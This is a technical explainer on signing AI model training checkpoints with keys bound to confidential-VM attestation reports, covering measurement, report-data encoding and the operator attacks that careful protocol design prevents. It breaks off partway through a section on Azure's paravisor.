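# Signing Model Checkpoints with Keys Bound to Hardware Attestation Reports

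## What is an attested signing key, and what does it need to work?

An attested signing key is a cryptographic key that a program creates inside a protected virtual machine. The processor signs a statement that ties the key to the software running there. In AI training, such a key can sign a run's checkpoints. A checkpoint is the saved state of the run at one step. It usually consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the optimizer state (further numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight), spread over many files. Anyone who later receives the weights can use the signature to trace them to particular software on a genuine chip, without having to trust whoever ran the job.

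### What an ordinary signature shows

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string (32 bytes for SHA-256, 48 for SHA-384). The same input always gives the same output, changing one bit gives an unrelated output, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output. A short hash can therefore stand for a very large set of files. The checkpoint digest is a single hash that commits to a checkpoint's entire contents.

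A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. This check doesn't establish whose public key it is. For that, the reader needs a certificate, which is a signed message in which one party declares that a public key belongs to a certain person or device. Certificates form chains. A manufacturer uses its root key to sign the certificate of an intermediate key, which is then used to sign the certificate of a key in one particular chip. A reader who already has a trustworthy copy of the root public key can check every certificate in the chain.

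A developer could sign checkpoints without attestation by hashing each one, signing the digest and publishing the public key. The signature would show that a holder of the private key signed this digest and that the files have not changed since, but not which program produced them. The developer could have trained on undisclosed data, or taken the weights from a different run, and still signed the files with the same key.

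The training platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) is an example of the ordinary arrangement. Engineers submit jobs to it, and the platform records hashes during training and signs the results. Its prototype uses one key pair for everything, under the platform's own management. The paper suggests that a production version could give each organization its own key, for instance in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. This would make the key harder to steal, but it doesn't close the gap, because such a module signs whatever digest its owner hands it. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, make the general point about records of origin: "Without a hardware root of trust, provenance is a claim." (Kettle is a system for building software and has nothing to do with model training, but the problem is the same.)

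### The confidential VM and its report

A virtual machine (VM), or guest, is a simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others under the control of a program called the hypervisor. Normally the hypervisor can read and rewrite everything in the guest's memory, including signing keys. In a confidential VM, the processor protects the guest's memory and registers from the hypervisor and all other software on the host. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Both are types of trusted execution environment (TEE).

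*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version does this. The memory controller encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and the hardware also encrypts the guest's registers when it pauses. A system-wide table records which guest owns each page of memory and at what address the page belongs, so a guest that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The host software therefore cannot read a private key in such memory or alter the program that uses it without detection.

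Protection alone proves nothing to an outsider, who also needs to know what is running. So the hardware hashes the guest's initial contents as it loads them. On SEV-SNP a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, does this page by page. In simplified form, the running digest after page *i* is

D(i) = SHA-384( D(i−1), SHA-384(page i), address, page type, permissions )

and the final value is the measurement. Because each step takes in the one before, the measurement changes if anyone alters a byte of an ordinary page, moves it, or loads the same pages in a different order.

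In a typical launch, according to Asad and colleagues, the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the kernel's command line, the initial file system in memory and the starting state of the CPU. It does not cover anything the guest loads after boot, whether from a mounted disk or over the network, so a training script on an ordinary disk could change completely without changing the measurement. One remedy is to put a hash of the disk's contents somewhere that the measurement does cover, such as the kernel command line, and have the kernel check each block against that hash as it reads it. Linux has a mechanism for this called dm-verity. An attested signing key for checkpoints needs a similar check, because otherwise the measurement identifies the operating system but not the training code.

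Once the guest is running, it can request an attestation report. On AMD this is a binary record of about a kilobyte, which the Secure Processor fills in and signs. It contains the measurement, the versions of the machine's firmware and microcode (the TCB, or trusted computing base, version), and flags such as whether the host may debug the guest. It also has a 64-byte field, the report data, which the guest can fill with any data. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) states that the firmware "does not interpret this data". It only copies the bytes into the report, where the signature covers them with the rest. TDX has a field of the same size, and IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft standard for encoding such evidence, lists a nonce, a public key or the hash of something larger as possible contents. A nonce is a fresh random value from the verifier, the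 person or program checking the evidence. Its presence in the report shows that the guest requested the report after receiving the nonce and is not replaying an old one.

The vendor attestation key signs the report. AMD's Secure Processor derives this key from secrets fused into the chip at the factory and the TCB version, so a different chip, or the same chip with different firmware, has a different key. A chain of certificates connects the key to AMD's root. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data center operators, describes a longer process. The hardware first produces an internal report. A protected program on the same host, the Quoting Enclave, then checks that the report came from this host and signs it with a key whose trust is rooted in Intel. Intel calls the result a quote, and it serves the same purpose as AMD's attestation report.

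### The construction in five steps

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026), which covers running models on private data but not training them, describes attestation in its simplest form as a signature over the hash of the code and a nonce. This signature can convince a verifier that certain code is running now, but it doesn't authenticate files the code writes later. An attested signing key fills this gap by placing a public key in the attestation report's report data.

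1. The operator launches a confidential VM from an image that contains, or commits by hash to, the training software and a small signing program. The processor computes the measurement.
2. The signing program creates a key pair in the VM's encrypted memory. The private half stays there.
3. The signing program puts a commitment to the public half into report data and requests an attestation report, which the hardware signs with the vendor attestation key. Only software inside the VM can choose the contents of that field, which is why the report also tells a verifier where the private half is.
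4. Each time the training software saves a checkpoint, the signing program computes the checkpoint digest, writes it into a checkpoint statement together with the job configuration and the position in the run, and signs the statement with its private key.
5. The developer publishes the attestation report, the public key, and the checkpoint statements with their signatures, next to the weights.

A verifier follows the same path backwards, from the files to the statement, then to the key, and then through the report to the chip maker's root certificate, making several checks along the way. The hardware has no special role after the third step. AMD's and Intel's firmware has no checkpoint-specific features, and signing a checkpoint requires no special instruction.

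The first three steps are established practice outside training. For example, the storage system in *CVM-Store* (2026) creates a key pair when its confidential VM starts and puts the public key and a nonce from the user in the attestation report. The user then encrypts a configuration, including the disk key, so that only this VM can read it. For encryption, the private key only has to stay inside the VM. A training job would use its key to sign, so it must also control what gets signed. If the signing program accepts any digest sent over the network, it acts as a hardware security module with an attested key, and its signatures establish no more about training than those in *AIBoMGen*. The measured code must compute the digest itself from the state that the training software in the same VM has just produced. The signing program also needs protection from that training software, and SEV-SNP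 offers privilege levels inside the guest for this purpose.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

The construction uses the hardware's threat model. Asad and colleagues assume an actively hostile hypervisor that can do the following at any time: write to any part of the host's memory, change the mapping between guest and physical addresses, and pause or snapshot the guest. Cloud staff with administrator access, other tenants, the network and the storage are also untrusted. For checkpoints, the main adversary is an operator who wants to present one set of weights as the product of a run that never produced it. If this operator swaps files in storage, the digests no longer match. If they boot an altered image, the measurement changes, and if they use a key from outside the VM, it has no accompanying attestation report.

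The verifier trusts the chip maker's manufacturing, custody of the root keys and firmware. This trust has been broken before. Researchers extracted the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive their vendor attestation key, which is enough to forge reports. The verifier also trusts the measured code. A measurement identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe, so an image with a backdoor still gets a valid report. Someone has to read the source and rebuild the image to learn which measurement to expect.

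The hardware has two more limits. Vendors do not rule out side channels, which are leaks through timing or shared caches. They also do not promise that the job will run. Signing does not prevent the operator from stopping the VM at any time or deleting a checkpoint along with its statement.

Of the attacks that the threat models exclude, physical attacks deserve the most thought here. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges that attackers with access to the motherboard could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of guests, but announces no fix because the attack lies outside the published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on a device that sits on the memory bus and reads the encrypted traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope, and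 describes how this one works on recent Xeon processors. The attackers record the ciphertext of predictable data and build a dictionary from ciphertext back to plaintext. These notices contradict a company's claim, relayed in RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

This is often tolerable for a customer renting machines in a cloud, because a cloud company usually has little reason to forge a customer's evidence. Asad and colleagues point out that under this threat model the customer does not trust the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor, while trusting it, as the physical host, not to probe the chips. But when an AI developer trains in its own data center and offers the signatures to outsiders as proof of what it did, it owns the machines and may gain from a false statement.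 The assumption is therefore weakest in one of the cases where outsiders would most want the evidence. Hosting by a third party, or some control over physical access, would have to compensate for this weakness.

### An example job

As a running example, a hypothetical developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) on 64 GPUs, split evenly across 8 machines. Each machine runs one confidential VM with all 8 of its GPUs attached. Current hardware allows this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPUs start in a confidential state and the hardware encrypts the CPU-to-GPU link and the links among the GPUs.

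Each checkpoint stores 14 bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the weight at the precision used for most of the arithmetic, and the other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and the optimizer's two running averages, each as a 32-bit number. Each checkpoint is 980 GB, or 122.5 GB per machine if the machines share it equally. The run saves 200 checkpoints, which total 196 TB.

These sizes are realistic. Slides on the MLPerf Storage benchmark from OpenSFS (2026) list 912 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, and since 980 decimal gigabytes are about 912.7 binary ones, the two figures probably agree. NVIDIA's developer blog gives 782 GB in binary units, or 840 GB in decimal ones, using 12 bytes per parameter. Its count includes gradients but omits the high-precision copy of the weights. The same article reports that most teams save a checkpoint every 15 to 30 minutes, so the example's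 200 checkpoints would cover 50 to 100 hours of training.

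## Why does the report show where the private key is?

A verifier who concludes that a private key is inside a certain confidential VM relies partly on the hardware's signature and partly on knowing how the software in that VM behaves. The signature alone is not enough because an attestation report has no field for a private key's location. The hardware signs whatever 64 bytes the guest supplies, including random bytes or someone else's public key.

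### What the hardware establishes

According to AMD's firmware specification, a valid signature proves that the report data came from the guest that the report describes. So if the measurement is M and the report data is D, the report proves that a guest launched with measurement M asked for a report containing D, but it doesn't prove anything about what D means.

The guest has to send its request for a report through the hypervisor, so at launch the firmware puts four communication keys into the guest's encrypted memory. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes how the guest uses one of these keys to encrypt the request and protect it from alteration. The host can also request a report about the guest, but the firmware then fills the report data field with zeros and marks the report as host-requested, so an operator needs the help of code inside the guest to get a chosen public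 key into a report.

AMD's white paper *AMD SEV-SNP Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020) gives the example of a VM that publishes a public key and requests a report containing the key's hash. A third party can then verify that "this public key is associated with this ...". The hardware alone does not support the stronger claim that the key was created in the VM.

### From the measurement to the key

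Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, describe a protocol with the same structure as checkpoint signing, though their system isn't for training models. It lets organizations that distrust one another combine their code and data in one confidential VM. A document called the commitment manifest lists the participants, their programs and the data each program may read. Before sending any data, a participant wants evidence that the VM will enforce this manifest. An agent inside the VM creates a key pair, with private key sk and public key pk, and obtains the report

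R = Attest(M, H(pk), n)

where H is a hash function and n is a nonce from the participant. The agent signs the manifest with sk and returns the report, the public key and the signature. The participant checks all of them before it releases its data. In a training run, the checkpoint statement would take the manifest's place.

The notation makes the three inputs look alike, but they have different origins. The hardware computed M at launch and the guest cannot change it, whereas the guest passed in the other two when it requested the report. The argument for where the key is has to start from M and go through the code that M identifies:

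1. The report is valid, so a guest with measurement M asked for a report containing H(pk).
2. The code behind M commits only to key pairs that it has created itself, so sk originated in that guest.
3. The code never releases sk, and the hardware hides the guest's memory from the host, so sk exists nowhere else.
4. The signature on a checkpoint statement matches pk, so the code behind M made it.

The hardware guarantees the first of these steps. The other steps also depend on facts about the software, which the verifier has to learn from the source code.

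The verifier must know what M stands for, and M must cover the program that handles the key. The 2cVM prototype may not meet this condition. Its agent is a Python service that starts when the VM boots, and the prototype uses only the processor's evidence. Many operating systems record the programs they load in a virtual TPM, an emulated security chip that accumulates hashes. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that on those systems the prototype would not correctly attest the upper software layers, which include the agent. A verifier could therefore have a valid report about the firmware and kernel but no evidence about the program that made the key.

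That program must also create the key itself. In the security model of Thijsman and colleagues, the agent generates a new key pair during attestation. But the prototype first looks for a key pair in an in-memory file system and generates one only if it finds none. This is harmless unless another program can put a key file there first, in which case the agent would commit to that key instead. The protocol description leaves out this kind of detail, so a reviewer has to read the code that runs. The reviewer should also check where the randomness comes from, since a host that can predict it can compute the same private key.

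Next, the key must never leave the guest VM. A program can leak it through a log, a crash dump or a backup, and the platform can also move the guest's memory. AMD's specification lets a guest have a migration agent, a separate confidential VM that can move the guest to another machine. The exported data include the key that encrypts the guest's swapped-out memory, so a migration agent could read a signing key with the host's help. AMD treats the agent as part of the guest's trusted computing base and tells verifiers to check its attestation report too. A guest without a migration agent can export itself, and in one mode the original keeps running afterwards. Two VMs could then hold the same signing key until the software in the original stops itself, as AMD expects it to.

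*Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (Zheng, Lai and colleagues, 2022) considers how much besides the private key has to stay secret in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and a server combines their updates. In the paper's design, the server combines them inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected region of memory that is smaller than a VM, and the enclave signs each round's combined model together with a round number. Because side-channel attacks had already weakened SGX's secrecy, the design assumes that the host can see all the enclave's code and data, and relies only on the enclave computing and signing correctly.

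The paper's design gives up the secrecy of enclave memory, but the signing key must stay secret because a host that could read it could sign any model. The paper nevertheless suggests generating the key pair in that same memory. The design works only if the key has better protection than the rest of the enclave's memory. The same is true of checkpoints, because the evidence survives a leak of the weights but not of the signing key.

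Finally, other code in the guest must not be able to request a report containing a value it chose. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how guest software requests a report through a device named /dev/sev-guest. The report includes a privilege level but does not identify the program that requested it. In the 64-GPU example, each VM runs a training script with many third-party libraries. If a malicious library could open the device, it could create a key pair, obtain a report with the correct M and send the private key to the library's author. SEV-SNP's privilege levels offer a way to prevent this.

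An outsider might be able to get a report that appears to commit to their own public key without running code in the guest, if the signing program copies a caller's 64-byte nonce straight into report data. The outsider could send the hash of their key as the nonce. The 2cVM prototype avoids this by hashing the nonce and putting the result in one half of the field and the hash of the signing key in the other.

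In some systems the program that requests the report doesn't hold the private key. In TEEVISOR, the system in *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), one component requests a report that commits to another component's public key, along with a nonce and a code identity. After a key server verifies the report, it accepts all later reports that the second component signs. A reviewer of such a design also has to check how the public key gets from one component to the other.

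TLSLatch, from *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), attests encrypted network connections without changing the encryption library. The library creates a temporary key pair for each connection, and an observer elsewhere in the VM reads the public key from the traffic. Since anyone on the network can see that key, the observer must first establish that a connection inside this VM produced it. The report covers the public key, but the assurance that the private key stays protected comes from the approved kernel and encryption library.

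### A key from outside

Suppose the developer in the example wants all 8 machines to sign with one key and keep it across restarts. The image includes a start-up script that downloads a private key from the developer's storage, and M covers the script. At boot, the script loads the key and requests Attest(M, H(pk), n). The hardware signs the report, and every check succeeds. The chip is genuine, the software is the published image, the nonce is fresh and the public key matches.

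However, the developer still has a copy of the private key. Months later, they could train a different model on ordinary machines with undisclosed data, write a checkpoint statement that gives the original job configuration, and sign it with that key on a laptop. A verifier could not tell this signature from one made inside the VM. The image differs from a sound one by only a few lines in a start-up script, and only someone who reads the source code behind M would notice the difference.

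Building the private key into the image would be even less safe, because the host could copy the key before the guest ran. AMD's white paper *AMD SEV-SNP Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* warns that the initial image is unencrypted and should contain no secrets.

Supplying keys from outside the VM is sometimes the right design. The same white paper describes an owner who checks a VM's report and then sends the VM a disk key or other secrets. This works for an owner who only wants to hide data from a cloud company, but not for a developer whose own account of the run is in question.

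### A guest exploited before it asks

A report can also be misleading when the image is sound. Asad and colleagues point out that an attacker who exploits a guest before it requests attestation could make the guest commit to a key the attacker controls.

Suppose the developer's image creates its own key, never exports it and imports nothing. The image also starts a small network service for job instructions, and this service has a memory bug. The operator launches the unmodified image, so the hardware computes the expected M. Before the signing program starts, the operator sends the service a malformed message and gains control of the guest. The operator has already created a key pair on a laptop. Code injected into the guest requests a report with the hash of that public key and the verifier's current nonce. M has not changed, because the hardware finished computing it at launch.

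A reviewer would find this flaw harder to spot than the imported key. The program that holds the key handles it correctly, and the flaw is in a different program that never handles keys. Guarding against it means auditing all the software that runs before the report is generated, or keeping that set of software very small.

Creating the key and requesting the report before the guest opens a network connection or reads any training data leaves an attacker less to exploit. But AMD's firmware lets a guest request any number of reports at any time, so someone who takes over the guest an hour into the run can still obtain a second report, with the same M, for their own key. The guest could prevent this by giving up access to the reporting interface once it has its first report. A verifier can also check the report ID, which stays the same for a guest's lifetime, and refuse a second key from the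 same VM. Neither measure helps if the attacker reads the original private key from the guest's memory.

### Proof of possession

A guest can commit to a public key without having the matching private key. Suppose company B's image takes its public key from a configuration file. B could copy company A's public key into the file, get a report for it, and present A's signed checkpoints as the output of B's own machine.

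Proof of possession is the usual defence. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge, the other party signs it with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature with pk. B would fail unless A signed the challenge for B.

The test shows that whoever answers can currently obtain signatures from the private key. It can't show where that key is or how many copies exist. In the imported-key case, the VM and the developer's laptop would both give valid answers. The attacker who exploited the guest would also pass. If the measured code creates its own key, as the argument from M requires, the guest already has the private key, so the test adds little.

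For checkpoints the gain is smaller still, because each signed statement already shows that someone with the private key signed it. A separate challenge adds only that somebody can use the key today. If the key existed only in the VM's memory, nobody should be able to answer a challenge after the VM has shut down. A correct answer could then even count against the developer, because it would suggest that the key had been copied out of the VM.

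The test also lets a dishonest verifier obtain a valid signature on a false checkpoint statement, by sending the bytes of that statement as the challenge, if the signing program signs any challenge it receives. To prevent this, the program should begin every message it signs with a fixed label for that message's purpose, so that nobody can reuse an answer to a challenge as a checkpoint statement.

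### Trusting a new key in practice

Takayama (2026), in *[Hackathon 3/3] Implementation experience*, gives a practical account of how a server can come to trust a key it has never seen. It concerns TEEP, an IETF protocol for managing software inside trusted execution environments, and has no connection with model training. An agent inside the protected environment communicates with a management server. The agent has the server's public key in advance, and a separate verifier has the expected measurements, including the agent's. The exchange then goes as follows:

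1. The agent starts, creates a signing key pair inside the protected environment, and contacts the server with an empty message.
2. The server returns a signed request for attestation, with a challenge.
3. The agent checks the server's signature and obtains evidence that binds its new public key to the challenge.
4. The agent puts the evidence into a response and signs the response with the new private key.
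5. The server passes the evidence to the verifier, checks the response's signature with the attested public key, confirms that the challenge is its own and still fresh, and stores the key as trusted.

The signature on the response proves possession of the private key, so no extra message is needed. The server can be confident that the key originated inside because the verifier's measurements identify the agent's code.

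Because attestation takes a relatively large amount of work, Takayama also tried a version in which the server starts with an ordinary request for information, such as a list of installed components. If the server already trusts the agent's key, it can verify the signed reply at once. Otherwise, it requests attestation. This adds one round trip for a new key but avoids repeating attestation on every later connection. Similarly, a verifier could establish trust in the key once and then check only the signatures on the example run's 200 checkpoints.

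The prototype used software-generated evidence in a simplified format, without a hardware quote. It therefore tests the order of the messages but does not show that the agent's private key was in protected memory.

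## How does a public key fit into 64 bytes of report data?

Most public keys are too long for the 64-byte field, or leave too little room for a nonce. The usual solution is to put a hash of the key in report data and send the key separately. The verifier hashes the key it received and compares the result with the hash in the report. The hash can also cover facts about the key, such as the job it belongs to. But the signing program and the verifier must agree on exactly which bytes go into the hash. A careless layout can let an attacker pass off their own key as the VM's.

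### Key sizes

| Public key | Size in bytes | Bytes left of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 32 |
| P-256, compressed | 33 | 31 |
| P-256, uncompressed | 65 | does not fit |
| P-384, compressed | 49 | 15 |
| P-384, uncompressed | 97 | does not fit |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | does not fit |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | does not fit |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | does not fit |

Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, has 32-byte public keys, which leave exactly enough room for a 32-byte nonce. A P-256 public key is a point on an elliptic curve with two 32-byte coordinates. The uncompressed format adds a byte to identify the format, which makes the key 65 bytes long, one byte over the limit. The compressed format keeps one coordinate and adds a byte that lets the reader recover the other. The resulting 33-byte key fits, but leaves too little room for a 32-byte nonce.

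A developer might choose ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers, because people may still be checking signatures on model weights many years from now. For now, it would protect only part of the chain. *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*, a comparison by the vendor enclaive based on AMD's January 2025 specification, lists ECDSA on the P-384 curve as the only algorithm for signing the report. An attacker with a large quantum computer could break that signature and forge a report with their own ML-DSA key in it.

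AWS's Nitro Enclaves have separate fields for a public key, user data and a nonce. Anjuna, whose software runs on them, limits each field to 1,024 bytes, which is too short for any ML-DSA public key.

### Sending the key beside the report

Once the report data holds the public key's hash, the key can travel over an untrusted network or sit on an ordinary web server, since any change to the key would change its hash.

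The verifier also needs the data that was hashed, and a protocol can easily omit it. Takayama (2026), in *Proposal to Carry Raw Report Data in TEEP Protocol messages*, describes this problem in TEEP, the IETF protocol for managing software in protected environments. The agent puts its new public key and the server's challenge into one structure, which is generally longer than 64 bytes, so it places a hash of the structure in report data. TEEP's messages had a field for the resulting evidence but none for the structure, so the server could verify that the evidence was genuine but could not connect it to the agent's key.

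In February 2026 Takayama proposed an optional field, `raw_report_data`, to carry the original bytes. After a separate verifier has approved the evidence, the server hashes those bytes and compares the result with the report data. The proposal covers requests as well as responses, because the agent may also ask the server to attest itself.

A developer who publishes checkpoints must also keep a small companion file for each attestation report, containing the bytes that the guest hashed. If the developer loses this file, the report is still genuine, but no one can use it to identify the key unless they can reconstruct the bytes from other records.

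### Layouts in use

Some systems include the nonce in the hashed data, and others put it next to the hash. Kettle, the software build system of Arko and Asad, does both. The first 32 bytes of the field hold the SHA-256 hash of a document that describes the build and contains the nonce from the build request. The remaining bytes hold the nonce itself, so anyone can read it directly from the report. Kettle hashes this document instead of a public key because it uses no signing key of its own.

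Edgeless Systems' *Attested TLS* describes how Contrast, a product for running containers in confidential VMs, hashes a nonce and a public key together. The party that wants evidence sends the nonce. The other party creates a key pair for that connection and requests a report with the hash in report data. The first party receives the public key when the connection opens, so it can compute the expected hash itself. Using a single hash leaves room for one that fills all 64 bytes, such as SHA-512, but a reader can't check the nonce without the key.

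One hash can also cover several keys. Phala runs a gateway to AI models inside a TDX machine, and the gateway has keys for signing receipts, encrypting messages and TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections. Phala's *Attestation report* shows how the gateway lists these keys in a "keyset" with an expiry time. The report data commits to the keyset and the caller's 32-byte nonce, and each later receipt includes the keyset's digest. A training VM could do the same for its checkpoint key and the key it uses for network connections, without a second report.

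Tinfoil, another company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, fills the field without a nonce. According to its documentation, the second version of its format puts a hash of the TLS key in the first half and a raw 32-byte encryption key in the second. Secret Network puts both a TLS certificate's fingerprint and the nonce from the GPU's own attestation in the field.

Intel Trust Authority is a service that checks attestation evidence for other companies. For TDX, Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) describes report data as a SHA-512 hash over the nonce, "runtime data" from the guest, and optional user data. The runtime data can be up to 1 MiB, which is ample room for any kind of public key. Intel's client software computes the hash, but developers who write their own client have to compute it the same way.

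A note on the same page could easily confuse that developer, because it calls for a SHA-256 hash of the runtime data in the lower 32 bytes of the field. The note probably describes SGX. Intel documents that its SGX client requires a SHA-256 hash, whereas its published TDX client uses SHA-512 (Intel, 2024). A client that followed the wrong rule would produce genuine quotes that the service rejects.

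Some of these systems bind the report to the encrypted connection instead of a long-lived key, which has notable security advantages according to *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*. Umbra does this by hashing the nonce with a secret derived from the TLS session. This works well for a user who is connected to the server, but a checkpoint needs a commitment to a key because the session will have ended long before most people download the weights.

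### What else belongs in the hash

The hash should cover a purpose label, such as "checkpoint-key", so that a verifier knows what the key is for. It should also cover a format version, so that the developer can change the layout later and verifiers will still know which rules apply. The algorithm should be included too, because the same 32 bytes can be an Ed25519 signing key or a key for an unrelated encryption scheme.

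The hash includes a job identifier, which ties each report to its run even when several runs share an image. If the developer trains twenty models with the same software, all twenty runs have the same measurement M, so a verifier can't use M to tell which run a key belongs to.

The hash of the job configuration has a similar role. The configuration lists settings such as the dataset, learning rate and number of steps, and the guest usually loads it after boot, when the hardware has already computed M. If the signing program hashes the configuration at start-up and includes the hash in report data, the report records which configuration the VM had before the first training step. Each checkpoint statement also contains the configuration, so a verifier can check it against the report. As with the key, the verifier relies on the measured code to compute these values correctly.

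Finally, the nonce shows that the guest requested the report recently. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft format for signed records of individual AI responses, requires the party checking freshness to supply the nonce, because one that the VM invents does not protect against replay. For a training run, that party might be an auditor who is present at launch. Someone who downloads the weights a year later did not choose the nonce and has to trust the auditor that it was new.

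The checkpoint digest can't be in this hash. The signing program requests the report before training starts, when no checkpoint exists.

### Two layouts an attacker could exploit

The simplest way to combine several values is to join their bytes and hash the result. This is dangerous when the values vary in length. Suppose the signing program accepts a nonce of any length from the operator and computes

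D = SHA-512( nonce ‖ public key ‖ job description )

where ‖ means that one value follows directly after another. A verifier gives the operator a 32-byte nonce N. The operator creates a key pair on a laptop, with public key A, and sends the signing program a 64-byte "nonce" made of N followed by A. The VM's real public key is K and its job description is J, so the program hashes N ‖ A ‖ K ‖ J. Those bytes have two readings:

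| Bytes | Meaning to the signing program | Meaning to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| N | first half of the nonce | nonce |
| A | second half of the nonce | public key |
| K | public key | start of the job description |
| J | job description | rest of the job description |

The operator gives the verifier A as the key and K ‖ J as the job description. The hash matches, and the nonce and measurement are correct. If the verifier accepts any job description that comes with the report, it trusts a key whose private half is on the operator's laptop. The operator doesn't have to run code in the guest or break any cryptography.

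Fixed lengths prevent this. Umbra checks that each of its two values is exactly 32 bytes before joining them. In Intel's service the nonce carries Intel's own signature, so an operator could not lengthen it unnoticed. The published code of Aspens, a trading service whose signing program produces TDX quotes, hashes each value separately first:

D = SHA-512( label ‖ SHA-256(key list) ‖ SHA-256(image digests) ‖ SHA-256(caller's data) )

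Each of the last three parts is now 32 bytes long, so nobody can move the boundaries between parts. Aspens starts the key list with the number of keys, then gives each key a one-byte type tag and a four-byte length.

The label in this formula prevents a report made for one purpose from passing as a report made for another. Suppose the training image puts SHA-256(public key) in the first half of report data and a nonce in the second. The image also attests configuration files on request, using the same layout with SHA-256(file) in the first half. The operator writes a file containing only the 32 raw bytes of an Ed25519 public key from their laptop and asks the VM to attest it. The resulting report looks exactly like one for that key.

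If the signing program puts "checkpoint-key" in front of the key before hashing, this file no longer works, but the operator could write a new one that starts with the same label. So configuration files need their own label in front of the part the operator controls, and so does every other kind of data that the image can place in the field. Aspens includes the purpose and version in its labels, as in `aspens-signer/reportdata/v1`.

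### One set of values, one set of bytes

Even with an unambiguous layout, the same information can be encoded in more than one way. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, a program can add spaces or reorder the fields without changing the meaning, but the hash changes completely. A nonce can be written as 32 raw bytes or as 64 hexadecimal characters, with letters in upper or lower case. Phala accepts only lower case.

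A canonical encoding allows only one way to write each value. Kettle uses a canonical form of JSON, and Phala uses the standardized form in RFC 8785. CBOR, a more compact binary format, also has a deterministic encoding. Ordinary CBOR lets a program write the number 1 as the single byte `01` or as the two bytes `18 01`, but the deterministic encoding requires the shortest form and a fixed field order. Tsyrulnikov requires this field order for AIR receipts and tells verifiers to reject any receipt with an unknown or repeated field.

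Rejecting repeated fields matters because a file could otherwise contain two public keys under the same field number. One program might then use the first key and another the second, even though both computed the same hash.

### The example job, byte by byte

In the hypothetical 64-GPU run, each of the 8 VMs creates its own Ed25519 key and describes it in a CBOR map, a list of numbered fields. The developer calls the run "run-70b-01". The encoding has 138 bytes:

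| Position | Bytes in hexadecimal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `a7` | a map with 7 fields |
| 1–16 | `01 6e 63 68 65 63 6b 70 6f 69 6e 74 2d 6b 65 79` | field 1, purpose: the 14-character text "checkpoint-key" |
| 17–18 | `02 01` | field 2, format version: 1 |
| 19–20 | `03 27` | field 3, algorithm: −8, a standard code for Ed25519-type signatures |
| 21–32 | `04 6a 72 75 6e 2d 37 30 62 2d 30 31` | field 4, job: the 10-character text "run-70b-01" |
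| 33–67 | `05 58 20`, then 32 bytes | field 5, SHA-256 hash of the job configuration |
| 68–102 | `06 58 20`, then 32 bytes | field 6, the verifier's nonce |
| 103–137 | `07 58 20`, then 32 bytes | field 7, the public key |

Every text or byte string starts with its type and length. In field 1, `6e` means "text, 14 characters". In the last three fields, `58` means "byte string, length in the next byte", and `20` is hexadecimal for 32. If an operator sent a 64-byte nonce, its length byte would be `40`, and the verifier would see a nonce of the wrong size instead of a different public key.

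The signing program then computes

report data = SHA-512( the 138 bytes )

which fills the 64-byte field exactly. With SHA-256 the hash would fill only half of it, and the program would have to set the other 32 bytes to an agreed value such as zero. If the developer switched to ML-DSA-65, the encoding would grow to about 2,060 bytes while report data stayed the same size.

The developer publishes the 138 bytes with the report. A verifier hashes them as they are and compares all 64 bytes of the hash with report data. It then decodes the map, rejects it if it breaks the deterministic rules, and checks each field. The purpose must be "checkpoint-key", the verifier must support the version and algorithm, and the job and configuration hash must match the run. The verifier uses field 7 to check signatures on checkpoints only after these checks succeed. The files for the 8 VMs differ in their keys,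 and in their nonces if the verifier sends each VM a different one. They total 1,104 bytes, compared with 980 GB for a single checkpoint.

### When the guest does not control the field

All this assumes that the signing program can choose the report data. enclaive found that AWS and Google's cloud allow this on AMD machines but Microsoft's Azure does not. On Azure, Microsoft runs its own software layer, the paravisor, inside the confidential VM beneath the customer's operating system. The paravisor contains a virtual TPM with its own keys. According to Microsoft's documentation, the report data holds a hash of a JSON text called the runtime claims. These claims include two of the virtual TPM's public keys, some of the VM's settings, and a 64-byte value called `user-data`.

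The customer's software can set `user-data` by writing to a reserved storage slot in the virtual TPM. The signing program in the example would put its SHA-512 hash there. The commitment then takes two steps:

user-data = SHA-512( the 138 bytes )

report data = hash( runtime claims, which include user-data )

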